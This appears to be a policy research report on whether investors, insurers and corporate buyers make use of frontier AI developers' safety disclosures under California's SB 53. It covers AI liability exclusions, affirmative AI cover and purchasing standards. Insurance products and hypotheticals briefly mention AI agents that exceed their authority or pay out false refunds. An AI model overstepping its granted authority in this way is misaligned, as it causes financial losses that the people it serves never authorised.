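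In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) tracked US coal mines as they moved between private and stock-market ownership. When a listed company took over a mine, violations with a low probability of causing an accident rose by nearly 57 per cent, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2 per cent. The whole effect came in years when coal prices were falling, which suggests that managers under pressure to protect profits took risks whose consequences would probably not appear soon.

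Both results can be true. Disclosure may have made listed companies' mines safer than they would otherwise have been, while shareholder pressure still left them more dangerous than under private owners. Gilje and Wittry found no rise in the violations most likely to cause an accident, but listed companies took more chances with rare events. This is worrying for AI because rare events are also the main subject of frontier AI disclosures.

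### Share prices after companies report cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI incident reporting because it also concerns failures in software. In 2023 the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. These reports are public and name the company, unlike the incident reports that AI developers send to California.

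Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 of these filings from 36 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 per cent between the last close before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 per cent on average, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent. Leading AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so the overall average is a poor guide to what they would lose.

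Block did not subtract general market movements, so some of the fall could have other causes. Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, compared share prices after 48 filings with funds that track each company's sector. The average fall after five days was 3.09 per cent before adjusting for sector movements and 3.12 per cent afterwards, so those movements explain little of the result.

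A few extreme cases matter more. One company in the sample, Meta Materials, lost nearly 62 per cent on the eighth day after its filing for reasons not directly linked to the incident. Ostertág and Stanek may also count some attacks more than once, because they treat amended reports as separate records. Their list contains three filings from Key Tronic, an electronics manufacturer, between May and August 2024. Block counts Key Tronic as having had three incidents, but the company may have suffered one attack and updated its report twice.

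### Do cyberattacks reduce share prices at all?

Larger studies use news reports instead of SEC filings. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 attacks on US listed companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were greater when outlets such as the *Financial Times* and CNN covered the attack, and when the company had not been attacked before. The mining study also found that losses depended on the channel and were largest after the first report. A developer with a long history of publicised incidents might therefore lose less from each new one.

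*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a Swiss study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not yet been peer-reviewed, covers the same years, and its results at first appear to agree. It estimates a total loss of $277 billion from 167 incidents at 73 North American companies. The average loss was about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median was only $123 million, so a few very large companies account for much of the total.

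The Swiss team then asked whether chance could explain the average fall. The usual test divides the average by a measure of its uncertainty to get a t-statistic. By convention, a value above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant. The team argues that earlier studies understated the uncertainty in two ways.

First, an incident can make share prices more erratic as well as lower. Suppose a group of shares normally move by about 1 per cent a day. After cyberattacks, some fall by 6 per cent and others rise by 4 per cent, with an average fall of 1 per cent. That average looks convincing when compared with the shares' normal movements, but the correction compares it with the much wider spread after the attacks, and by that measure it could easily be chance.

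Second, shares in similar companies tend to move together. If investors turn against technology companies in general, ten falling technology shares provide less evidence than ten unrelated falls. To allow for this, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by:

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their returns after removing general market movements. The team found an r of only 0.012, but with 48 companies even that raises the uncertainty by 25 per cent.

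The team applied its fullest method to 126 incidents at 48 companies and found an average abnormal return of −0.78 per cent over three days. The t-statistic was −2.43 uncorrected, −1.81 after correcting for correlation, and −1.03 after also allowing for greater volatility.

The correlation correction may be too strict here. Statisticians developed such corrections for events that affect several companies at once, but most of these attacks struck different companies on different days. Even without the correction, the final figure would be only about −1.3, which is not significant.

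After the corrections, the best estimate of the typical loss is still just under 1 per cent, but the data are also consistent with no loss. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report larger losses in dollars, but the biggest companies dominate a dollar average, so those figures don't show whether the typical company lost value.

Investors may still punish particular kinds of incident. Maréchal and colleagues found that data breaches cost companies 1.3 per cent of their value on average, or $1.9 billion, a result that is statistically significant at the 10 per cent level. However, they tested eleven types of incident, and about one would be expected to reach that level by chance even if none had any effect.

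Lenders may react as well. Maréchal and colleagues review a study by Jensen and Paine (2023) of US local governments that suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. The governments' borrowing costs barely changed in the first month. Over the next two years, they spent more on information technology and their bond yields fell, which Jensen and Paine attribute to lower cyber risk. This fits the theory that lenders reward precautions, although the fall in yields took two years and the attacks may have prompted the spending.

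### When every company discloses the same risk

A rule can also make disclosures less informative. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on how companies should disclose cyber risks. Li, No and Wang (2018) found that the risk factors companies disclosed predicted later breaches less well after the guidance, because companies had begun to mention cyber risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it.

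For example, suppose that 20 of 100 companies will suffer a breach. At first only 30 companies warn of cyber risk, including 15 of the 20 that will be breached. An investor can then put the chance of a breach at 50 per cent for a company that gives the warning and 7 per cent for one that doesn't. After the guidance, all 100 companies give the warning, so the investor can only put each company's chance at the average, 20 per cent. No company has said anything false, but the warning no longer helps investors choose between them.

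SB 53 could have the same effect, because every large developer must now publish a safety framework. Before the law, developers that published one showed some willingness to invite scrutiny. Investors now have to compare what the frameworks contain, which takes more work.

Voluntary disclosure seems to have been more informative. Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010), whose study Maréchal and colleagues also review, compared 1,641 companies that volunteered information about their security with 19,266 that did not. The market placed a higher value on the companies that disclosed. The disclosure may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may be more willing to talk about their security. But that willingness would also explain why a voluntary statement is useful to investors, and why it becomes less useful when every company has to make one.

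Incident-reporting laws may encourage companies to hide problems. Ostertág and Stanek cite Cao, Phan and Silveri (2024), who studied 3,615 US companies and found that laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches increased the risk of a later share-price crash. Other work they cite links this to managers holding back bad news. If managers delay bad news until they can no longer contain it, investors learn of several problems at once.

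### Cyber insurance and multi-factor authentication

Cyber insurance is a common example of insurers improving safety. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, writes that insurers became nervous about cyber cover in the 2010s because they couldn't assess the risk. She argues that, as a result, measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) became standard.

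Many insurers made the control a condition of cover, as Trout also notes. It suits insurance because it is cheap, blocks a common type of attack and is easy to ask about on an application form. But Riedenstein gives no data on when insurers introduced the requirement or how many companies adopted the control because of insurers. Software suppliers and regulators were also promoting it, so its adoption can't be attributed to insurers alone.

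Schwarcz and Wolff, by contrast, found that most cyber premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry. A company might install multi-factor authentication to get a policy, then have little financial reason to improve its security further. Insurers also got much of their information by asking applicants directly, so the cyber market is better evidence of how insurers use private questions than of how they use public disclosure.

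It is harder to establish whether losses fell, and insurers' profits are a poor guide. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70 per cent. If it raises premiums to $150 million and claims stay the same, the ratio drops to 47 per cent, but its customers are no safer. An insurer can also reduce its claims by turning away companies with weak security, even if those companies continue to suffer attacks. To show that the requirement prevented losses, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without it, as the mining study did for disclosure.

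The evidence from cyber insurance therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that insurers can get more companies to adopt a known precaution, but much weaker support to the claim that they reduce total harm, which is the goal of regulation by insurance.

### How far the comparisons apply to frontier AI

In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a published discussion of the mining study, Glaeser and Guay (2017) ask where and when disclosure in SEC filings would spread information in the same way. The answer is uncertain for frontier AI, which differs from mining in several ways.

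| | Mining | Cybersecurity | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can count | Injuries and deaths per hour worked | Breaches, claims and recovery costs | Test results and some incidents, with no standard measure of catastrophic risk |
| Past losses | Decades of federal records | Thousands of recorded incidents | Almost none at the catastrophic level |
| Number of companies | 151 SEC-registered owners, with about 24 mines each | Many insured companies in every industry | A few developers |
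| Outside checks | Two or more inspections a year, four or more underground | Mostly insurers' questionnaires | Required audits start in Illinois in 2028 |

Mining injuries are frequent enough for researchers to detect a 13 per cent fall within a few years. If each of six AI developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be one about every 17 years on average, and no study could detect a 13 per cent fall in that rate within a human lifetime. Researchers would have to rely on substitutes such as test results.

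Cyber insurers have far more experience to draw on. Romanosky (2016), whom Maréchal and colleagues cite, analysed more than 12,000 cyber events and found an average cost of $6 million but a median of $170,000. An insurer can learn a great deal from the many small losses before a large one occurs.

Insurers also need many customers to tell whether a safeguard works. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies and half use multi-factor authentication, it might see 100 claims from that half and 200 from the rest, which is strong evidence that the control works. It can't make that comparison between five or six AI developers, each with different models and safeguards. It could eventually compare the thousands of businesses that use those models, but mostly for everyday failures.

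Mining companies also had more money at stake than AI developers do under SB 53. The inspectorate imposed over $152 million in fines in 2011, and an imminent danger order could halt work at once. Shareholders could therefore use a safety filing to spot costs to the company as well as dangers to miners. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a poor safety framework points to a much smaller direct cost.

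Christensen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to private companies, because part of the effect probably came through the stock market. A private developer has no daily share price that could fall after a bad report, and its investors can usually react only when it next needs money.

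## Evidence from insurance policies and underwriting

Private AI developers have no daily share price, but they buy insurance, as do the businesses that use their models. Insurers usually renew these policies once a year, so they can regularly ask about safety and adjust the price. Their policy wordings, regulatory filings and public statements suggest that they have done little of this so far. Many have instead obtained the right to exclude AI from their policies.

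### Exclusions for generative AI

A commercial general liability policy is the standard cover for a business that injures someone, damages their property or harms them through its publicity, for example by defaming a competitor. An insurer can add an exclusion to remove a class of losses from cover. Many insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. ISO published a set of AI exclusions in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms and details of a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

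| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products a business has sold and work it has finished | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
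| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of any AI |

The three Verisk forms do not address one common AI loss. If a model puts a wrong figure in a client's report, the client may lose money without anyone suffering injury, damage or defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, deals with such losses, and Berkley wrote its exclusion partly for those policies.

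The reach of an AI exclusion depends largely on how closely the AI must be linked to the loss. "Arising out of" could include quite remote connections. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells business insurance, on a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate or design decision. If that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job. Hamilton Insurance Group's wording is even broader, excluding claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers.

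Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A claimant's lawyer could therefore eliminate the defendant's coverage just by mentioning AI in the lawsuit, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Berkley also excludes claims about a company's policies and procedures for AI, which include a frontier developer's safety framework. If shareholders sued the developer's directors for ignoring the framework, insurance with this exclusion would probably not pay.

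These exclusions depend on whether AI played a part in the loss, regardless of how careful the company was, so a business can't regain its cover by choosing a model with better safety results. Speakers at an industry briefing noted that insurers' definitions of AI don't separate a company's own tools from services it buys (Independent Agent, *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*). An insurer could reward care by adding the exclusion only for customers it considers risky, but there is no evidence yet that insurers do this.

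### What 2,369 filings show

Licensed insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators. Trades Coverage searched these filings for generative AI exclusions and found 4,078 records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. A year earlier there had been no such filings.

Some later accounts misstate this figure. Rosanes (2026) calls the filing records policies in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes all 2,369 records as general liability exclusions, although they also cover other types of insurance, such as errors and omissions.

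A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, and one decision can produce many filings. If an insurer files two forms in each of 40 states, the number of filings on record could rise by 80 before any customer loses cover. AIG had filed by April, but it said that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 republished by Hindustan Times. AIG has also said it has no current plans to use the exclusion, according to CSIS.

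State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to a report in The Information, a technology publication, cited by CSIS. More than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions.

It is harder to find out how many policies contain an AI exclusion. A Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited and advises businesses to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents, which can also apply to AI losses. But Lucas (2026) reported in November, in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. The filing count also leaves out specialist insurers outside the state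 filing system, so use could be wider in that part of the market.

### Silent cover and the brokers' objections

Until an insurer adds an exclusion, most AI losses fall under policies that neither name nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent AI cover. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise places the vast majority of AI agent risk in silent cover. Three Aon employees are among its co-authors, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

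If Aon is right, safety disclosures can have almost no effect on the price of insurance, because an insurer that charges nothing for AI risk cannot offer a discount for lower risk. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

Insurers may still pay AI claims under silent cover. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists several AI losses that existing policies may cover, including privacy violations, business interruption and investigations of companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. However, a policyholder may not know whether it is covered until a court decides. For example, CSIS points to a February 2026 Delaware ruling that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, although those claims did not concern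 generative AI.

Brokers, who negotiate on behalf of insurance buyers, dislike AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, head of the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an AI exclusion, Hindustan Times reported. Because Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker, its position may discourage insurers from using the exclusion forms they have filed. It puts pressure on insurers to keep covering AI, but not to find out how safe it is.

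### Policies that expressly cover AI

A few insurers sell affirmative AI cover, which pays for AI losses named in the policy. These insurers must price AI risk, so they have the strongest reason to read safety information. The sources for the table are CSIS, Hindustan Times and, for Cowbell, National Law Review.

| Provider | Customers | What the policy covers | Limit or start date |
|---|---|---|---|
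| Munich Re | Companies with a specific AI application | Performance below an agreed level | Up to $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Companies with AI agents | Liability for harm the agents cause | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla | Businesses that use AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Testudo | Medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI | Lawsuits over that use | On sale since January 2026 |
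| Cowbell | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents | Agents that exceed their authority, expose data or give unsafe output | Due 1 January 2027 |

Munich Re, a reinsurer that has sold this kind of cover since 2018, offers something close to a performance guarantee. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as an error rate of no more than 5 per cent on a particular task. If the actual error rate is 8 per cent, the policy pays out. Munich Re therefore needs to know how well the model performs that task, and a developer's report on catastrophic risks is unlikely to include this information.

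Cowbell's policy could restore some of the coverage that the Verisk forms remove, because it may cover claims for bodily injury and property damage. It may also pay when an AI agent sends money to the wrong place or when someone hijacks a company's AI account and runs up charges. Trades Coverage's review of the filings had found no standard replacement for the coverage that contractors stood to lose.

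Affirmative policies can also have large gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. A strict reading of the black-box exclusion could rule out nearly every large language model. When a developer releases a new version of a model named in a policy, the insurer has a reason to ask what has changed, and a system card could help answer that question.

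National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that some insurers cover AI only up to a sublimit, a lower maximum for one type of loss within a larger policy. For example, a $10 million policy might pay no more than $500,000 for an AI error. Because the insurer can lose less, it has less reason to spend money investigating the AI.

### How an insurer might price an AI agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, an audit and an insurance policy (Fortune, 2025). Rune Kvist, a co-founder who used to work at Anthropic, compares this to car safety, where independent bodies rather than manufacturers run the crash tests. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers choose their own tests and describe the results themselves.

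A company must be certified under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, before AIUC will insure it. Outside evaluators then check the company's agent every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters test how an AI agent performs and try to make it misbehave. They also recommend asking what safeguards the system has, how well staff understand AI, how the company governs its use, and which standards it has passed an audit against. The group includes AIUC staff, insurers, brokers, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

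The price would then depend on the test scores, the system's design, its safeguards and the customer's line of business. Insurers normally rely on past claims, but AI changes too quickly for those to be a good guide, so insurers would partly use test results instead. These are recommendations, not AIUC's published rates, and AIUC and several other contributors profit from selling or arranging insurance.

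A simple version of the calculation is:

expected claims = tasks per year × failure rate in tests × share of failures that controls miss × average cost

Suppose a retailer's AI agent will handle 1 million customer requests in a year. In tests it makes a costly mistake in 2 of every 10,000 requests, which would mean 200 mistakes. The retailer's own checks catch nine out of ten, leaving 20. If each costs $15,000 on average, the insurer should expect claims of $300,000. A safeguard that halved the mistake rate would cut this to $150,000, and the insurer could pass on part of the saving as a lower premium.

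A system card would help only a little here, because it describes the developer's model, not the retailer's agent. The retailer might use a very safe model but let it issue refunds without any checks.

A developer's safety matters much more to insurers if one fault in its model could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. Trout and colleagues note that three suppliers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, but they advise insurers to exclude losses that can't currently be insured because so many businesses could be affected together, such as losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier. If insurers follow this advice, they will have less reason to study the documents that frontier developers must publish, because they won't pay for the failures those documents mainly concern.

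### Cover for the developers themselves

A frontier developer needs far more insurance than a business that uses its models. Insurers that specialise in AI told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers benefit from making the risk sound large, but Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which it is paying from its own funds, according to CSIS.

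OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, arranged through Aon, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions conflicting figures. Cover of $300 million would equal a fifth of Anthropic's settlement, and OpenAI's policy might not cover copyright claims. Semafor also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

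The shortage seems to reflect the market's limited capacity, the total amount of cover insurers are willing to provide, rather than any insurer's view of a particular developer's safety framework. A developer would face the same limit however good its safety documents were. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would happily buy and could afford billions of dollars of cover, but nobody offers that much. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said much the same about capacity, and Anthropic also warns investors about it.

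OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. This would bring in an independent opinion of their safety only if the captive passed some of the risk to an outside reinsurer.

Small policies may still influence investors. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialist policies to the major developers partly to reassure investors and regulators, since a policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to take some of it. Underwriters often conduct a kind of informal audit by simulating how a system behaves and counting its errors. But an insurer that will never pay more than $50 million has little reason to investigate whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so investors can't learn much from a small policy about how severe a disaster could be.

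### Do underwriters use legally required disclosures?

No known application form, rate filing, policy or underwriter's statement refers to a legally required safety framework, system card or incident report. Underwriters may read these documents without saying so, and ruling that out would require reviewing many insurers' application forms and rate filings. Trades Coverage searched for exclusions, which show what insurers refuse to cover, not what they ask applicants.

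The closest thing to an example of underwriters using mandated disclosures comes from an interviewer's question. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, the interviewer told David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer at Reed Smith, that underwriters now ask for bias tests, rules on human supervision, model cards (documents that describe a model) and evaluation results. Halbreich responded with advice on policy wording and did not confirm the claim. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that underwriters use mandated disclosures, because an applicant may have written a model card about its own product voluntarily.

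There is better evidence that insurers ask customers how they use AI. According to CSIS, the specialist insurer Beazley requires customers to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover. *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal*, an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, predicts that questions at renewal will become more detailed and advises businesses to work out where they use AI before they apply.

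This change is recent. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 people in that insurance market. It found that underwriters collected little data on AI use and that most answers reflected opinion. Nearly half of the underwriters thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with another survey, in which only one in five businesses said that they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is consistent with underwriters not checking very closely.

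Insurers' complaints also help explain why the required documents attract so little interest. According to CSIS, the main obstacle is that insurers can't see which models customers use, what they use them for, or whether the controls customers claim to have exist. SB 53 doesn't require disclosure of any of this, because it applies to developers and not to their customers.

Past losses give insurers little information for pricing AI risks. CSIS lists costs ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It groups these as one type of failure, in which a system confidently produces false content, although the settlement concerned copyright and a $25 million case on the same list involved criminals who impersonated executives at the engineering firm Arup. An insurer would do better to price these risks separately, but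 would then have even fewer past losses for each.

Some of the insurance industry's requests suggest that existing disclosure laws don't give insurers the information they need. Trout and colleagues want governments to require public reports of severe AI incidents, similar to the SEC's rules for cyberattacks, and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other incidents. A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to some of them and public tests had become too easy to tell the best ones apart.

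One policy does refer to an AI law. According to CSIS, the insurer AXA XL offers cover for violations of the EU AI Act to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. This gives AXA XL an interest in whether its customers comply, but it does not show that the insurer reads the documents they produce under the Act.

### Advice to directors' and officers' insurers

Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, has advised underwriters of these policies to pay attention to SB 53. She argues that a developer's published framework could become evidence against its directors if it emerged after an accident that they knew of problems the framework did not mention. Complaints from employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation, could add to that evidence.

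Abrams's argument gives underwriters a good reason to compare what a developer publishes with what it does. But she writes about what insurers "may want to consider" and gives no example of one that has changed its questions or prices. She also suggests that a death linked to a chatbot's design would probably be a reportable incident, though it may well fall outside the act's narrow categories.

If underwriters followed her advice, more disclosure might not make insurance cheaper. A detailed framework contains more promises that shareholders can accuse the directors of breaking. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for two months before release, and another promises only "appropriate" testing. The first may be safer, but its directors are easier to sue if a test lasts only six weeks. An underwriter who cares mainly about lawsuits could charge the first developer more.

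Abrams also suggests that companies should read a developer's SB 53 disclosures before adopting its tools, because shareholders might later ask why they had not. Insurers could encourage this by asking about it on their application forms.

### When a disclosure becomes a reason not to pay

Insurers often make the applicant's answers on an insurance application part of the policy. Depending on the wording, a wrong answer may later allow the insurer to refuse a claim or cancel the whole policy.

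Suppose a company states on its insurance application that an employee approves every refund above $500. One team turns off this step without telling the risk manager who signed the form, and an AI agent then pays out $2 million in false refunds. If the policy is strictly worded, the insurer could refuse the claim because the answer was untrue, even though nobody meant to mislead it.

In the interview with Help Net Security, Halbreich advises companies to negotiate wording before they sign, so that a wrong answer counts against them only if it was important and they knew it was wrong. He would also limit the consequences to the people responsible and rule out cancellation of the entire policy. A risk manager is safer confirming that a rule exists than promising that everyone follows it.

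A developer that attached its safety framework to an insurance application would give the insurer dozens of commitments to check after a loss. Its lawyers would probably prefer to leave the framework out or make the commitments vaguer, which would make it less useful to insurers. On the other hand, the threat of losing cover could persuade a company to make sure its safeguards work as described. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the insurer checks the application before selling the policy or only after a claim.

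David Sacks, a venture capitalist who sits on a White House task force on AI, thinks the threat of losing insurance cover could help enforce a voluntary agreement between AI companies on internal controls. In a social media post that Hindustan Times describes, he said that if someone reported a safety issue internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors' and officers' cover.

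It could also make companies more reluctant to write problems down. A manager who knows that directors might lose their insurance because of a written report has a reason to raise the problem in conversation instead. Sacks cited no case in which an insurer had refused a claim on these grounds, so both the disciplining effect and the reluctance to write problems down are predictions. A policy could reduce this reluctance by protecting directors who acted promptly on a report and withdrawing cover only from those who hid it.

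### Does the insurers' retreat slow AI?

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they are regulating by withdrawing coverage. If exclusions become normal, it argues, businesses will face lawsuits they cannot insure against, and many will treat AI use as if it were illegal. It warns that in the worst case this could bring the AI revolution to a "screeching halt".

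Its best historical example is Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and exports fell sharply. But nearly all major oil ports require ships to have this insurance, whereas no comparable rule stops an uninsured business from using a chatbot. The comparison works better for a supplier whose customers insist on proof of insurance, which CSIS notes is a routine requirement. Even then, an AI exclusion would stop a sale only if the customer specifically required cover for AI.

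The claim that cover is disappearing also needs qualification. CSIS reproduces a table that sets 14 types of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance and marks about 80 per cent of the combinations as excluded. CSIS uses the table to illustrate insurers' retreat, but many of those combinations would not be covered even if policies had no AI exclusions. Patent infringement, for instance, needs a specialist policy whether or not AI is involved. Elsewhere, CSIS acknowledges that most existing policies probably cover AI.

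Surveys show that businesses want insurance for AI, but not that a lack of insurance stops them from using AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90 per cent wanted cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were concerned about errors and malfunctions. Insurance might ease that concern but would not remove it.

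Business spending on frontier AI, meanwhile, grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, who expected growth to accelerate in 2026. The 2025 growth shows that businesses were willing to adopt AI on a large scale while relying almost entirely on silent cover. Most of that growth came before the Verisk exclusions took effect, so it isn't evidence that exclusions are harmless.

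Researchers could test the CSIS claim by comparing AI adoption before and after renewal at similar businesses, some with a new AI exclusion and some without. Slower adoption after renewal in the first group would support the claim. CSIS offers no such comparison. Minnesota, which has no exclusion records, would be a weak comparison because it is only one state and many businesses there also operate in others. The CSIS forecast depends on insurers using the exclusions at the next renewals. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, sponsored the research, and one of the main recommendations is to license organisations to carry out such checks.

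Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS accepts that recent products partly support their view, but thinks the market will take too long to develop without government help.

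Neither side measures any effect on the development of new models. Slower adoption could reduce developers' revenue and leave them less to spend on training, but CSIS does not estimate by how much. Developers' own insurance falls far short of their possible liabilities, but this has not visibly stopped them from building larger models. If exclusions did reduce demand for AI, they would hurt every developer whose models businesses use, including the most careful, and a developer could not win those customers back by publishing a better safety framework.

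## Evidence from enterprise contracts and buyer surveys

Corporate customers can hurt a developer faster than insurers can, because they supply most of its income and can often stop paying at short notice. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, add that many have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. But corporate customers' purchasing rules, survey answers and spending show much more concern about privacy, reliability and price than about catastrophic risks.

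### What purchasing rules and standards cover

Large companies usually send a new software supplier a security questionnaire before signing a contract. One widely used example is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It covers topics including encryption, data access, and how the supplier handles security incidents.

Banks have less choice about checking their suppliers. US bank regulators issued joint guidance on this in 2023, and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Both cover any important technology supplier, so they focus on what could interrupt the bank's work or expose its data.

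ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation has suitable policies, assigns responsibility and assesses the effects of its AI systems. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so two certified developers could sell models with very different risks.

| Document | Main subject | Safety framework or system card | Incident notice |
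|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | Security and continuity of cloud services | No | Covers the supplier's process |
| US bank guidance | A supplier's finances, security, resilience and legal compliance | Not by name | Suggested as a contract term |
| DORA | Service levels, audits, incidents and how to leave a supplier | Not by name | Required for events that could seriously affect critical services |
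| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Information for users, with no duty to publish either document | A plan for informing users |

AIUC-1, the AI insurer's standard, comes closer to a safety test, but the certificate applies to the AI agent and the company that offers it. It does not show whether the developer of the underlying model has kept the promises in its safety framework.

A bank could still use these rules to ask a supplier for more, because its staff have to judge whether the supplier manages risk well, and a safety framework is relevant to that. But the rules let the bank decide whether to ask, and it can complete the usual checks without reading the framework.

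### Legal advice and actual requests

Some advisers want buyers to go further. Onit's *California Frontier AI Act*, a guide from a company that sells software to legal departments, tells buyers to require a supplier's safety framework, system cards and summaries of safety tests. It also recommends contract clauses that set deadlines for reporting incidents, preserve evidence and make the supplier fix the problem.

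Onit's suggestion that contracts define incidents in line with SB 53 could backfire, because the law's narrow definitions leave out most commercial losses. If an AI agent deleted the buyer's customer records, the clause might not require the supplier to tell the buyer that the same fault had already affected three other customers. A buyer would do better to define an incident by its effect on the service or the buyer's data.

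Onit gives no example of a company that has followed its advice. Better evidence of what large buyers want comes from Anthropic's talks with more than 100 customers in 2026. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, took part. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they wanted to settle four matters before using the most capable models:

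- who holds the data
- who holds the encryption keys
- what automated monitoring can see
- when a person may look at the data

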